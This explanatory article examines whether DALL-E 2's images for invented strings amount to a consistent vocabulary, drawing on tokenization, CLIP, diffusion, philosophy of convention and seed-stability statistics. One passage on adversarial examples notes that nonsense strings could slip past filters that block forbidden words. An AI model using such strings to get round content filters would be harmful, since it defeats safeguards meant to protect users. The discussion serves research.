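# When does a text-to-image model's response to invented strings count as a consistent vocabulary?

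## How an image generator reads a prompt, and the claim about DALL-E 2

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI presented in April 2022, could draw almost any subject in almost any style, but when a prompt called for a sign or subtitles, the letters in the image often formed no word in any language. Within two months, Daras and Dimakis (2022), two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, had typed some of those letters back into the system as prompts. They reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds and "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and they proposed that the model had a hidden vocabulary.

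The proposal links strings to concepts. A string is any sequence of characters, whether or not it is a word. A concept is the kind of thing an image shows, as people or a classifier judge it using a rule chosen in advance. Several steps of computation lie between the string and the concept. They matter to the claim because an image generator returns a picture for every string, even one that nobody has typed before.

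### From characters to subword tokens

Neural networks compute with numbers, so the first program in the chain, the tokenizer, splits the prompt into units from a fixed list and replaces each unit with its number on that list. If the list held only whole words, it would not cover misspellings or unfamiliar surnames. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, solved this problem in machine translation with byte-pair encoding, a technique they borrowed from data compression.

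The method builds its list from a body of text. It first splits every word into single characters and adds a symbol to mark the word's end. Then it repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, joins them into a new symbol, and adds that symbol to the list. After tens of thousands of rounds, common words have become single symbols, while rare ones remain in pieces. The resulting symbols are called subword tokens. Each is a fragment of text, often smaller than a word, that the model takes as one unit of input.

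Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first four merges produce a word-final "r", then "lo", then "low", then a word-final "er". The word "lower" is not among the four, but the tokenizer can split it into "low" and "er". The same merges would split the meaningless string "delower" into "d", "e", "low" and "er". An invented string such as "tinsed" contains none of the merged pairs, so it would be split into single letters, which are also valid tokens.

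The original method had a few exceptions, such as characters that never occurred in the training text. The tokenizer of CLIP, the OpenAI model that DALL-E 2 uses to process text, removes these exceptions by working with bytes, the small units in which computers store all characters. Voxel51, a software company that distributes a copy of the tokenizer, documents lookup tables that connect text with bytes. Only 256 different bytes exist, so a short list covers every alphabet and emoji.

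The model therefore received "Apoploe vesrreaitais" as it would any other input, as a sequence of familiar fragments. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) points out that the first fragments also begin the Latin names of two bird families.

### From tokens to a vector

A text encoder is the network that turns the tokens of a prompt into the vectors that steer the image generator. A vector is a list of numbers, which you can picture as a direction in a space with many dimensions. DALL-E 2 uses the text encoder from CLIP. Google's Imagen, from the same year, instead uses T5-XXL, a very large language model, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field.

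In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained CLIP to produce its vectors. They collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, which included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 images and their texts. One network turned each image into a vector, and the text encoder did the same for each text. Training adjusted both networks to raise the cosine similarity between each image's vector and that of its own text, and to lower it for the more than a billion mismatched pairings in each batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which reaches 1 when they point the same way.

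CLIP's tokenizer has a list of 49,152 tokens and converts all text to lower case, so "Apoploe" and "apoploe" are the same input. The encoder puts one marker before the first token and another after the last, passes the sequence through its layers, and takes the vector at the closing marker as the representation of the whole text. No part of that vector represents a single string independently of the rest of the prompt.

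This training gave CLIP no way to flag a text as meaningless, because every text in a batch had exactly one right image. A dictionary search returns nothing for an unknown word, but a text encoder turns any sequence of tokens into a vector with the same number of entries. That vector will lie closer to some captions than to others, if only slightly.

### From a vector to a picture

The remaining steps appear in OpenAI's own paper on the system, where Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, divide the work between two networks. Write y for the prompt, z for a CLIP image vector and x for the finished image. The probability of an image given a prompt then splits into two factors:

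P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

A network called the prior models P(z | y), using the prompt and its CLIP text vector to produce an image vector like the one CLIP would assign to a picture that fits the prompt. The decoder models P(x | z, y) and turns that image vector into a picture of 64 × 64 pixels. Two more networks enlarge the picture, first to 256 × 256 and then to 1024 × 1024, without using the prompt. The prior was trained on the vectors of real images, so it will probably produce the vector of a plausible picture even when the text vector doesn't resemble that of an ordinary caption.

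The decoder is a diffusion model, and so is the version of the prior that performed better in Ramesh and colleagues' tests. Training adds random noise to real examples and teaches the network to estimate the originals. To generate an output, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, while the vectors from the prompt influence the result.

The seed is the number that fixes this random noise for one image. The same prompt with a new seed gives a different picture, with another pose, another background and, where the prompt leaves it open, another subject. In DALL-E 2, the prior also starts from noise, so there is randomness before any pixels are generated. The prior draws two candidate image vectors and keeps the one that agrees better with the text vector. The same string can therefore lead to quite different image vectors on different runs, and a single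 picture of a bird shows the result of only one run.

Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same image if the batch or processor changes. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran six newer models on three types of graphics processor. Exact repeats of a run produced bit-for-bit identical images. When the same prompt and seed were run as part of a batch, most models produced a different image, and changing the processor had an effect of similar size. One diffusion model's images stayed close to the originals (structural similarity of 0.96 to 0.98, where 1 means identical), while a model of another type fell to 0.58. Most of the altered images were equally valid pictures for the prompt. This is somewhat reassuring for research on concepts, which doesn't require identical pixels, but the study's measures do not directly test whether the kind of thing pictured stayed the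 same.

The last ingredient is guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. At each step the network makes one estimate of the clean image with the prompt's vectors and one without them, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A value of s above 1 pushes the image further towards what the prompt contributes. To make the second estimate possible, Ramesh and colleagues blanked out the CLIP vector in 10% of training cases and the caption in half of them. Guidance makes images look better but less varied. In GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model, the camera angle, colours and sizes became more alike across images as s rose. DALL-E 2 kept more variety because the image vector from the prior had fixed the scene's content before the decoder began.

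A crisp picture is poor evidence that the model firmly associates an invented string with what the picture shows. Guidance amplifies weak associations in the vector as well as strong ones, and the decoder learned to make clean images either way. Agreement among many images from different seeds could count as evidence.

Some current generators don't use diffusion. Two of the six models that Conde and colleagues tested generate a picture one image token at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence. If such a model always picks the most likely next token, it has no seed to vary, so repeating a run with the same set-up gives no new information about a string.

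### How Daras and Dimakis found their strings

The steps above may explain why DALL-E 2 has trouble with spelling. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the CLIP vector does not record the exact spelling of text in an image, and that byte-pair encoding makes the problem worse. The model receives "low" as one number rather than as three letters, so it can learn to draw the letters only from training images that show the word written out. A prompt for a sign with the words "deep learning" produced signs with garbled versions of those words.

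Daras and Dimakis treated the garbled text as data, though others had noticed it and taken it for noise. They had query access, which means they could send prompts to OpenAI's service and look at the images, but could not inspect the vectors or any other part of the system. They chose a concept, such as vegetables, and asked for an image in which text about it was likely to appear, such as "A book that has the word vegetables written on it" or a scene of two people in conversation, with subtitles. They then transcribed the letters in the image and submitted all or part of the transcription as a new prompt to see what images it produced.

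The table gives the strings that the paper spells out, with the meanings that Daras and Dimakis proposed and the reservations they attached.

| String | Prompt for the image it came from | Proposed meaning | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicootes | Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles | Vegetables | None for this string in particular |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | The same | Birds | Sometimes flying insects when the prompt asks for a certain style |
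| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | The farmers again, in a repeat of the experiment | Bugs or pests | Only about half of the images |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea | Two whales talking about food, with subtitles | Seafood | The transcription is approximate |

They also mention that when they asked for the word "airplane", the model produced gibberish that often generated images of airplanes when they used it as a prompt, but they do not print that string.

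Transcribing the text in these images is less reliable than it looks. The letters are smeared and irregular, so somebody has to decide what they are. On their project page, Daras and Dimakis give the text from the whale picture as "Wa ch zod rea", one word shorter than in the paper, and at one point they spell the bird string "vesrreaitars". A tokenizer works on exact letters, so changing one letter can change the tokens. The researchers tested the string they typed, which may differ from the one the model drew.

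### What the paper concedes

Daras and Dimakis call their study of the strings "very preliminary" and are more cautious than the headlines were. The string they linked to bugs produced bugs or pests in about half of the images and other things, mostly animals, in the rest. Much of the text they tried gave random images. They found usable strings by selecting some of the words, running different pieces of generated text and checking which gave consistent images, and they write that finding more robust ones "is challenging and requires a lot of experimentation". They describe only "Apoploe vesrreaitais" as "much more robust". They looked for signs that the strings were misspelled words from other languages and found none, but did not rule this out.

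Apart from the "about half", the paper contains no counts, not even the number of strings tried or the number of images per string. This is a serious gap, because a search that keeps only successes will turn up some by luck. Suppose, with invented figures, that one meaningless string in fifty happens to give a first handful of images that look alike. Someone who tries a hundred such strings then has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of finding at least one that seems to mean something. An easy check is to generate a fresh set of images for the chosen string and count again. Without the counts, a reader cannot tell how far the result for the bird string exceeds what a long search would find by chance. The half-and-half result for the bugs string is also hard to judge, because nobody can say how often other nonsense strings would have produced an insect.

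The wording of the claim softened early on. It first spread on Twitter, and in June 2022 The Conversation described it as the claim that DALL-E 2 might have invented a "secret language". Critics objected, including Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst who had tried the strings with style words added. He answered that the model had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet, and Analytics India Magazine quotes his best guess as "random chance". The paper, which thanks several people on Twitter for their feedback, has "hidden vocabulary" in its title. This is a smaller claim, because a vocabulary requires strings with meanings but no grammar. Daras and Dimakis still refer to "the DALLE-2 language" on the project page.

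### The adversarial-example conjecture

Daras and Dimakis also conjectured that their strings work because they are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, meaning that the encoder's vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" lies close to its vector for "bird".

In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a network to make a gross error but would not mislead a person. The standard example is a photograph with faint noise added so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Ramesh and colleagues show that a cruder change can fool CLIP. It labels an apple "Granny Smith" with a probability of 100%, but when a piece of paper that reads "iPod" is stuck to the apple, it gives "iPod" a probability of 99.98%. The bird string does not fit the narrow sense, because nobody made it by slightly altering a normal prompt. Millière places it in a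 broader class of inputs that look meaningless and harmless to people but produce specific output. Both papers therefore raise the security concern that a filter that blocks forbidden words would let such a string through.

The conjecture is testable, but the paper reports no measurement of the distance between the two vectors. Radford and colleagues had released trained versions of CLIP, so anyone could use one to compute the cosine similarity between the string and "bird". The result would be only indirect evidence, because DALL-E 2 used a CLIP trained on more data, roughly 650 million pairs according to *Image Generation Models*. It would also need to be compared with results for other nonsense strings, because a single similarity score doesn't show whether two vectors are unusually close.

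The conjecture, if true, would explain the birds without showing that the string behaves like the word "bird". Nearness to a word by CLIP's measure does not determine what appears in the picture. When Ramesh and colleagues gave the decoder the CLIP vector of the apple with the "iPod" label, it kept drawing apples and never drew an iPod. And because the encoder computes one vector for the whole prompt, a string could be close to "bird" on its own but not when combined with other words.

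OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 12 May 2026 as the shutdown date for DALL-E 2, so nobody can retest the original system through OpenAI's programming interface. The published pictures are consistent with a real association, traces of Latin bird names, or a lucky find after a long search. Daras and Dimakis saw hints of something more in a prompt combining two strings, which produced birds eating bugs, and in a picture of whales whose subtitles produced seafood when used as a prompt. Separating words from noise would take further observations.

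## What "consistent vocabulary" could mean

Daras and Dimakis call their strings a hidden vocabulary, but in explaining their method they write only that the strings are "correlated with some visual concept (at least under some contexts)". The two descriptions need different evidence, because a string could make birds more frequent in a set of images without doing anything else that the word "bird" does.

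### A notation for the tests

Four things determine a picture: the model, the string, the rest of the prompt and the seed. The rest of the prompt is the string's context, and context[string] stands for the whole prompt with the string in its place. Then:

image = G(model, context[string], seed)

G is the whole generation process, and settings such as guidance strength count as part of the model. Daras and Dimakis got cartoon birds from "An image of a cartoon apoploe vesrreaitais", where the context is "An image of a cartoon [string]". If the string is the whole prompt, the context is empty.

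A person or a classifier then judges which concept the image shows:

concept = J(image)

The rule behind J has to stay the same throughout a study, but it can easily shift. When a change of style turned some of the birds into flying insects, Daras and Dimakis wrote in their caption that the concept, "something that flies", was constant across the styles. That may be true of the pictures, but the proposed meaning had been birds. Researchers who widen a category after seeing the images can make almost any string look stable. The wider category would be fair if they chose it in advance and applied it to other nonsense strings too.

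One image yields one concept. Many seeds yield a share, which estimates a probability:

p(concept | model, context, string) = images showing the concept ÷ images generated

Each test changes one argument of G. Changing the seed tests whether the concept comes back. Changing the string tests whether the result depends on the string. The most useful replacements are matched control strings, nonsense strings of similar length and form. The share of their images that show birds is the base rate for birds. Changing the context tests whether the concept survives in other prompts, and changing the model tests for transfer, meaning that the same string evokes the same concept in another model. In a test of combination, the context contains a second tested string. A round trip takes a string from an image that the model generated for a known subject and tests whether the string produces that subject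 again.

Comparisons between strings, contexts or models need many images on each side, preferably from the same set of seeds.

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that the string is associated with a concept, meaning that p(concept | string) is greater than p(concept | control) in the same model and context. Testing this requires counting how often the concept appears in images generated from the string and from many control strings. Suppose that "about half" for the bugs string meant 20 images out of 40. That would show an association if control strings gave insects in 2 images out of 40, but would be almost no evidence of one if they gave insects in 18.

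A word does more than that, because it evokes its concept stably across seeds and across the contexts where such a word makes sense, and it makes its own contribution to the prompt. We can see this contribution by comparing prompts that differ only in the string. If the string in "a cartoon [string] in the snow" is "bird", the picture should show a bird and keep the cartoon style and the snow. Changing "bird" to "fish" should change only the animal. A string that adds a bird but removes the snow has a strong effect on the picture, but it doesn't function as a noun.

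A vocabulary consists of many such words with different meanings. Some may be synonyms, like "sofa" and "couch", but a hundred strings that all produce birds would be one word with a hundred spellings. Four printed strings, only one of them robust, are weak evidence of a vocabulary, even if all four proposed meanings are right.

A language also has rules for combining words, so someone who knows both can work out what a new combination means. A 2022 commentary in The Conversation made this distinction, concluding that DALL-E 2 probably had no secret language and might at most have its own vocabulary. It noted that the strings did not necessarily combine into coherent pictures.

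The prompt for the birds eating bugs was "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", and it produced that scene in some of the images but not all. The English verb "eating" and English word order determine who eats whom, and the invented strings serve only as nouns. A language of the model's own would need strings that replace "eating" or mark who does the eating, and Daras and Dimakis report none.

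### Lewis and the missing community

The link between the sound of "bird" and birds is arbitrary. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how such a link can hold among a group of people. He started from coordination problems, in which people have to match their actions and can do so in more than one good way. Drivers, for example, need to agree on a side of the road, but either side will do.

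The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces his definition. A regularity R in the behaviour of a population is a convention if the following is true every time the situation recurs:

- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
- everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that all but at most one do;
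- there is an alternative regularity, incompatible with R, about which everyone would have the same preference if the others followed it.

All this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Signals fit the pattern, as in Lewis's example of the sexton of a Boston church, who hangs one lantern in the belfry to tell Paul Revere that the British troops are attacking by land, or two if they are attacking by sea. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* describes this as a game with two good solutions, because the reverse code would have worked equally well. The lanterns have meaning because the sexton's policy for hanging them matches Revere's policy for responding.

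Taken literally, Lewis's definition requires a population whose members expect one another to use "Apoploe vesrreaitais" for birds. No such population existed before Daras and Dimakis published the string, and there is no sign that DALL-E 2 had preferences or expectations about its users. The string would fail the definition whatever images it produced, so the definition cannot help separate a word from noise. Readers of the paper could also meet Lewis's conditions by adopting the string as a private code for birds, without any change in the model.

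Some philosophers think the definition is too strict even for people. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one. They fail Lewis's test because they know of no alternative, though they clearly have a language. Lepore and Stone point to honeybees, whose waggle dance directs other bees to nectar. The dance works as a signal even though the bees may have little choice in how they respond.

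Ruth Millikan's account of convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, does not require any reasoning. A convention is a pattern that people reproduce largely because there is a precedent, so different precedents would have led to different behaviour. A generator's response to "bird" comes close to meeting this definition, since different captions in the training data would have produced a different response. An invented string has no earlier uses to copy, unless its fragments carry over associations from real words.

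One could instead drop the requirement of a community. Henry Jackman notes that the question of what ties a population to its language is less pressing for anyone who thinks each person speaks an idiolect, a language of their own. A model could then have an idiolect too. But this standard is too easy to meet. Lewis, as Jackman quotes him, defined a language in the abstract as a function from "strings of sounds or of marks to sets of possible worlds", and there are infinitely many such functions. Once the model, the context and J are fixed, G also gives a function, from strings to shares of concepts. Every generator has such a function, even a useless one, so experiments have to show that the mapping has the structure of a vocabulary, not just that it exists.

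Lewis's match between sender and receiver does carry over to generators, and the round trip is based on it. The same model is both sender and receiver, since it draws the letters and later responds to them. DALL-E 2's training did not reward it for making the two agree, so agreement would be a real finding. Failure to agree would be weaker evidence against a consistent vocabulary, because a model may respond consistently to a string it never draws, just as a person may understand a word but never use it.

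His signals are also partly ambiguous. One lantern could mean "The British are coming by land" or "Prepare the land defences." Lepore and Stone find the same problem in "There's a bug on your back!" and "Swat the bug!", which suit the same occasions and call for the same response. Lewis answered that sentences share parts with other sentences, and that a consistent account of those parts will distinguish the two meanings.

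Strings in image generators need the same treatment. If a string on its own always produces a small bird on a branch, it could mean "bird", "branch" or "wildlife photograph", and generating more images with different seeds won't show which. Using the string in a prompt such as "a [string] on a dinner plate" might, because each meaning should produce a different picture.

### What a word contributes to a sentence

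In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) describe a requirement that does not depend on a community of speakers. They argue that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others, a property they call systematicity. For example, no native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". They contrast this with learning from a phrase book. Someone who had memorised a huge phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

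Systematicity is a fair requirement for the claim that an image generator has a language. Fodor and Pylyshyn used it to argue that the mind is not, at the level of thought, a network of simple connected units, and image generators are networks of that broad kind. But the criterion concerns which abilities occur together, whatever the machinery, and a researcher can test for it by swapping two strings in a prompt.

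A set of strings could fail every swap and still be a vocabulary. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves say that systematicity belongs to the mastery of syntax and not to the lexicon. A person can learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer", so the phrase book is a good model for vocabulary.

Their principle of compositionality, on the other hand, holds that, as far as a language is systematic, a word makes approximately the same contribution to every expression in which it occurs. "Approximately" allows for idioms such as "kicked the bucket", where "bucket" loses its usual meaning, and for ambiguity. "Chicken" means the animal in "feed the chicken" and the food in "chicken to eat". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the context selects one of two existing meanings. If the words "feed the" could create the animal meaning by themselves, "feed the veal" would be as natural as "feed the chicken".

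Tests of image prompts can use the same reasoning. If "a [string] singing on a branch" gives a bird, the researcher should replace the string with control strings, as Fodor and Pylyshyn substituted "veal". If those also give birds, the bird comes from the context rather than the tested string.

Gareth Evans proposed a related requirement for thought, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). *The Generality of Particular Thought* says that, under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, *a* is H and so on, and that *b* is F, *c* is F and so on, for some reasonable range of cases. The article raises objections to the arguments for a strong version and defends a weaker one.

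For an image generator, the constraint can be tested with a grid of prompts. The rows are "bird", "fish", the tested string and some control strings, and the columns are contexts such as "a cartoon [string]", "a [string] in the snow" and "a [string] made of glass". A string that works as a noun should do about as well across these contexts as "bird" does. Evans wrote about thinkers, and a full grid would not show that a generator thinks. The grid is still a fair test of behaviour, provided that the range expected of the string is based on the model's results with real words. If "a bird made of glass" often produces a bird behind glass, the same mistake should not count against the string.

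### "Bat", slang and a table of random meanings

The word "bat" evokes an animal in "a bat hanging in a cave" and a wooden club in "a player swinging a bat". It still counts as a word because it has only a few senses and the context selects between them predictably. A definition that required the same concept in every context would exclude it.

A string that produces birds in one prompt and flying insects in another could be ambiguous, like "bat", but then something in the prompts should explain the switch. Daras and Dimakis changed the style, which would not normally turn "bird" into an insect. Alternatively, the string could have a single broad meaning, such as "flying animal", but then insects should also appear when the string is the whole prompt. Generating more images could test both explanations.

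If a string works in one generator and fails in another, that is only weak evidence that it is not a word. The two models learned from different material, so the string may be like slang. If the pupils of one school call their library "the tank", an outsider asked to draw the tank will draw an armoured vehicle, but "the tank" is still the pupils' word for the library.

People can understand words that are even less stable than slang. Lepore and Stone discuss improvised meanings, such as words coined for a single occasion, which listeners understand without any established convention. Listeners can use the situation and guess at the speaker's intentions, but a generator has only the prompt, and no speaker intended the string to mean birds. If an invented string produced images of birds once and never again, nobody could distinguish that from chance, so it is reasonable to require repetition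 for strings of this kind.

A text-to-image generator could have a table that assigns a concept at random to each of a million nonsense strings. Before each image is generated, a program would replace every listed string in the prompt with the English word for its concept, so "vicootes" might become "umbrella". The strings would then pass the tests across seeds, strings and contexts as well as the English words do, and the model could combine them wherever it could combine those words.

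Strings can count as a vocabulary without a natural link to their concepts, because human words lack one too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtually all philosophers now accept that the association between a word and its referent is arbitrary, with a few possible exceptions such as onomatopoeia. The entries also don't need to be connected to each other, if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that people learn vocabulary in largely independent pieces.

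The table lacks users and a history of use. If its designer handed out copies, it would become a code like the sexton's lanterns, without any change to the model. What's missing is therefore a fact about people, which matters to whether "vicootes" is a word of a human language but not to whether it works as a word in this generator. The claim about DALL-E 2 could be true only in the sense that "vicootes" works as a word in the generator.

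The verdict is different if the table lists whole prompts, with a separate lottery for each. "Vicootes" might always give umbrellas, "a cartoon vicootes" trains and "two vicootes" a beach. Every prompt would be stable from seed to seed, yet "vicootes" would contribute nothing of its own. As with the phrase book, only a change of context can expose this. A designer could fill in the likeliest test prompts so that they looked orderly, so the test should include some contexts that nobody would have anticipated.

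DALL-E 2 probably resembled neither table. The Conversation reported that removing single characters from the strings seemed to corrupt the images in very specific ways. A plain table would have no entry for the altered string, but a model that builds its response from subword tokens can still respond to the tokens that remain. Where such a response comes from is a separate question from whether the string works as a word.

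### Ordinary words as the pass mark

Some of the tests are necessary, so a string that fails one of them does not support the claim. Others are only diagnostic. They help explain an association or show how far it extends, but a genuine word could fail them. No test is sufficient alone, because a string can pass any of them for the wrong reason. In the simplest case, the model gives the same default image in response to many unrelated prompts it does not recognise, which would make every unknown string look perfectly stable.

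| Test | Status | How a string could pass without being a word |
|---|---|---|
| Stability across seeds | Necessary for a word | The model gives the same default image for any unknown string |
| Distinctness | Necessary: a difference from control strings for an association, and from other tested strings for a vocabulary | The string produces a recognisable colour or texture but no concept |
| Stability across contexts | Necessary for a word, allowing for a few predictable senses | The contexts supply the concept |
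| Combination by rules | Necessary for a language only | The scene is a familiar one, and the model fills in the rest |
| Transfer | Diagnostic | Both models respond to the same fragment of a real word |
| Round trip | Diagnostic | The letters in the image are a misspelling of a real word |

There is a strong case for calling a string a word in a model if it passes the tests across seeds, control strings and varied contexts. This leaves open how well the string must do, but requiring perfection would be too strict. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that DALL-E 2 could draw both senses of an ambiguous English noun in the same picture, and that one word sometimes changed the properties of two different objects. Some ordinary English nouns would therefore fail in DALL-E 2 if every word had to make a single, separate contribution.

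Researchers should therefore run ordinary words through the same contexts and seeds, apply the same J, and let the results set the pass mark. For a given context, a simple measure is:

relative score = (share for string − share for controls) ÷ (share for ordinary word − share for controls)

A score of 0 means that the string does no better than other nonsense strings, and a score of 1 means that it does as well as the ordinary word. For example, if the string on its own produces birds in 80% of images, "bird" produces them in 95%, and control strings produce them in 5%, the score is 75 ÷ 90, or 0.83. If the string's rate falls to 50% in a crowded street scene and the rate for "bird" falls to 60%, with the controls still at 5%, the score is 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82. The score barely changes because the scene is harder for the model and affects the string about as much as the English word.

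The result depends on which English words the string is compared with. "Bird" is far more common in captions than "nightjar", and a string might score as well as one but lower than the other. Since "nightjar" is also a word, the comparison should include rare and ambiguous nouns as well as common ones, and researchers should choose them before they see the results. A string whose scores fall within the range for those nouns works as well as English words do in that model.

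A poor generator would make the test unreliable rather than too easy. Its ordinary words would hardly beat the control strings, so the score's denominator would be close to zero. Small changes in the counts would then change the score a lot, and researchers could not tell words from noise. They should check the gap between ordinary words and control strings before they test any invented string.

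## Does the same string give the same concept on every seed?

Seed stability is the share of a string's images that show the proposed concept when only the seed changes. The seed here sets the randomness of image generation, not of training. Because the share is estimated from a limited number of images, it needs a confidence interval, as well as a base rate from control strings for comparison.

### How many images are enough

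A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method takes the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors, but it fails for a string with a perfect record. If all 16 images show a bird, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, as if 16 pictures could prove that the bird will always appear. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a share p from n images, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

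(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Images showing the concept | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 81% to 100% |
| 73 of 73 | 100% | 95% to 100% |

Daras and Dimakis reported bugs or pests in "about half" of the images for one of their strings. If that meant 5 out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters. Even if all 16 images in a sample show the same concept, the true rate could be as low as about 81%, and almost one image in five would then show something else. Raising that lower limit to 95% takes 73 images without a miss.

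The base rate is uncertain too. Suppose the tested string gives insects in 5 images out of 10 and control strings give them in 1 out of 10. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven. If the counts were 20 out of 40 and 4 out of 40, chance would not be a plausible explanation. The control images should come from many different strings, because 40 images from a single nonsense string show only what that string tends to produce.

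*Seed Selection for Human-Oriented Image Reconstruction via Guided Diffusion* (2025) summarises research by K. Xu and colleagues, who found that certain seeds consistently lead to particular visual patterns. Using the same seeds for the tested string and the controls exposes both to the same patterns. Both should also run on the same processor and in batches of the same size, because of the effects that Conde and colleagues measured.

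### Fraser's experiment with 354 strings

Daras and Dimakis gave no counts, but Fraser later did in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a single-author preprint from February 2026. Fraser tested hundreds of strings in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator that anyone can download and run.

Fraser started with "Crungus", a made-up word that drew attention online in 2022 because image generators kept drawing a similar creature for it. He suspected that its sounds were responsible. A phonestheme is a cluster of sounds that recurs in words with related meanings, such as the "gl" in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter". Fraser joined openings such as "sn" to middles such as "udge" and endings such as "oid". After discarding dictionary words, he had 200 strings of five to nine letters.

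He compared these with 100 random pronounceable strings, such as "diwoz", and 50 strings of consonants, such as "nkblq". He also included four words that he expected to give a consistent picture: "mushroom", "fungus", "goblin" and "crungus" itself. He put each string into the prompt "a [string]" and ran it on the same 16 seeds, which made 5,664 images.

Fraser scored each string by Purity@1, the share of its 16 images whose most similar image among the other 5,663 came from the same string. He measured similarity using CLIP's image vectors.

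| Group | Strings | Mean Purity@1 | Median | Strings scoring 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from phonesthemes | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 7 |
| Random pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 2 |
| Consonants only | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |
| Known words | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 1 |

The gap between the first two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001), but it is only 0.55 standard deviations, so the groups still overlap a good deal. Leaving out the strings with perfect scores hardly changes the gap (the means are then 0.35 and 0.19), so it does not depend on a few exceptional strings.

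The cause of the gap is less clear. The groups differ in at least two ways besides the use of phonesthemes, which Fraser calls the only systematic difference. His random strings have at most five letters, so they are shorter than most of the phonestheme strings and are not matched controls. His method also recreated real words, such as "crash" from "cr" and "ash" and "broom" from "br" and "oom". The experiment shows that some kinds of nonsense string give more recognisable sets of images than others, but not that the sounds are the reason.

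Fraser's results are too imprecise to support his further conclusion that being pronounceable makes no difference by itself. The random strings did not score significantly higher than the consonant strings (p = 0.158), but his figures are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for pronounceable strings to an advantage of about 0.16, which is as large as the gap between the phonestheme strings and the random ones.

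### What Purity@1 measures

If the images were unrelated to their strings, an image's nearest neighbour would come from the same string 15 times in 5,663, or about 0.3% of the time. The consonant strings averaged 14.1%, roughly fifty times as much, so even an unpronounceable string can produce recognisably similar images. But their median was 0, which means that more than half of the consonant strings had no matches at all.

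The shared seeds probably make such matches harder to get. Each seed gives all 354 strings the same starting noise, while each string's own images all use different seeds. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* that common measures of image similarity, including CLIP's, change more when the seed changes than when the prompt's style words change. An image may therefore resemble another string's image from the same seed more than it resembles its own string's other images.

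A string can have a signature without having a concept, because its images could match only in colour scheme, drawing style or garbled letters. Even a perfect score, which Fraser describes as evidence of a tight, self-contained cluster, doesn't require a single concept. Each image needs only one close match from the same string, so sixteen images consisting of two teapots, two owls, two trams and five more such pairs could score 1.0.

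The measure can also miss a consistent concept. If a picture for "fungus" most resembles one for "mushroom", it counts against "fungus" even though it shows a fungus. Purity@1 thus mixes stability across seeds with distinctness from other strings. The score also depends on the pool, because adding strings can take matches away from a string but can't give it new ones. Scores from experiments of different sizes are therefore not comparable. The Wilson interval doesn't apply to them directly either, because two images are often each other's nearest neighbour, so their matches are not independent trials.

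The measure is strict even for known words. Of the four, only "mushroom" scored 1.0. Fraser does not list the other three scores, but only 14, 8 and 5 matches out of 16 fit the group's mean, median and standard deviation. One of these scores belongs to "crungus", so at least one of the ordinary English nouns "goblin" and "fungus" scored 0.5 or lower. A pass mark of 1.0 would exclude that noun, but four words are too few to set a better mark.

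### From seven perfect scorers to three

The groups differ in their mean scores, but their rates of perfect scores do not clearly differ. Seven of 200 phonestheme strings (3.5%), 2 of 100 random strings (2%) and 1 of 50 consonant strings (2%) had perfect scores. If these ten perfect scores had been distributed at random among the 350 nonsense strings, the phonestheme group would have received seven or more about 31% of the time.

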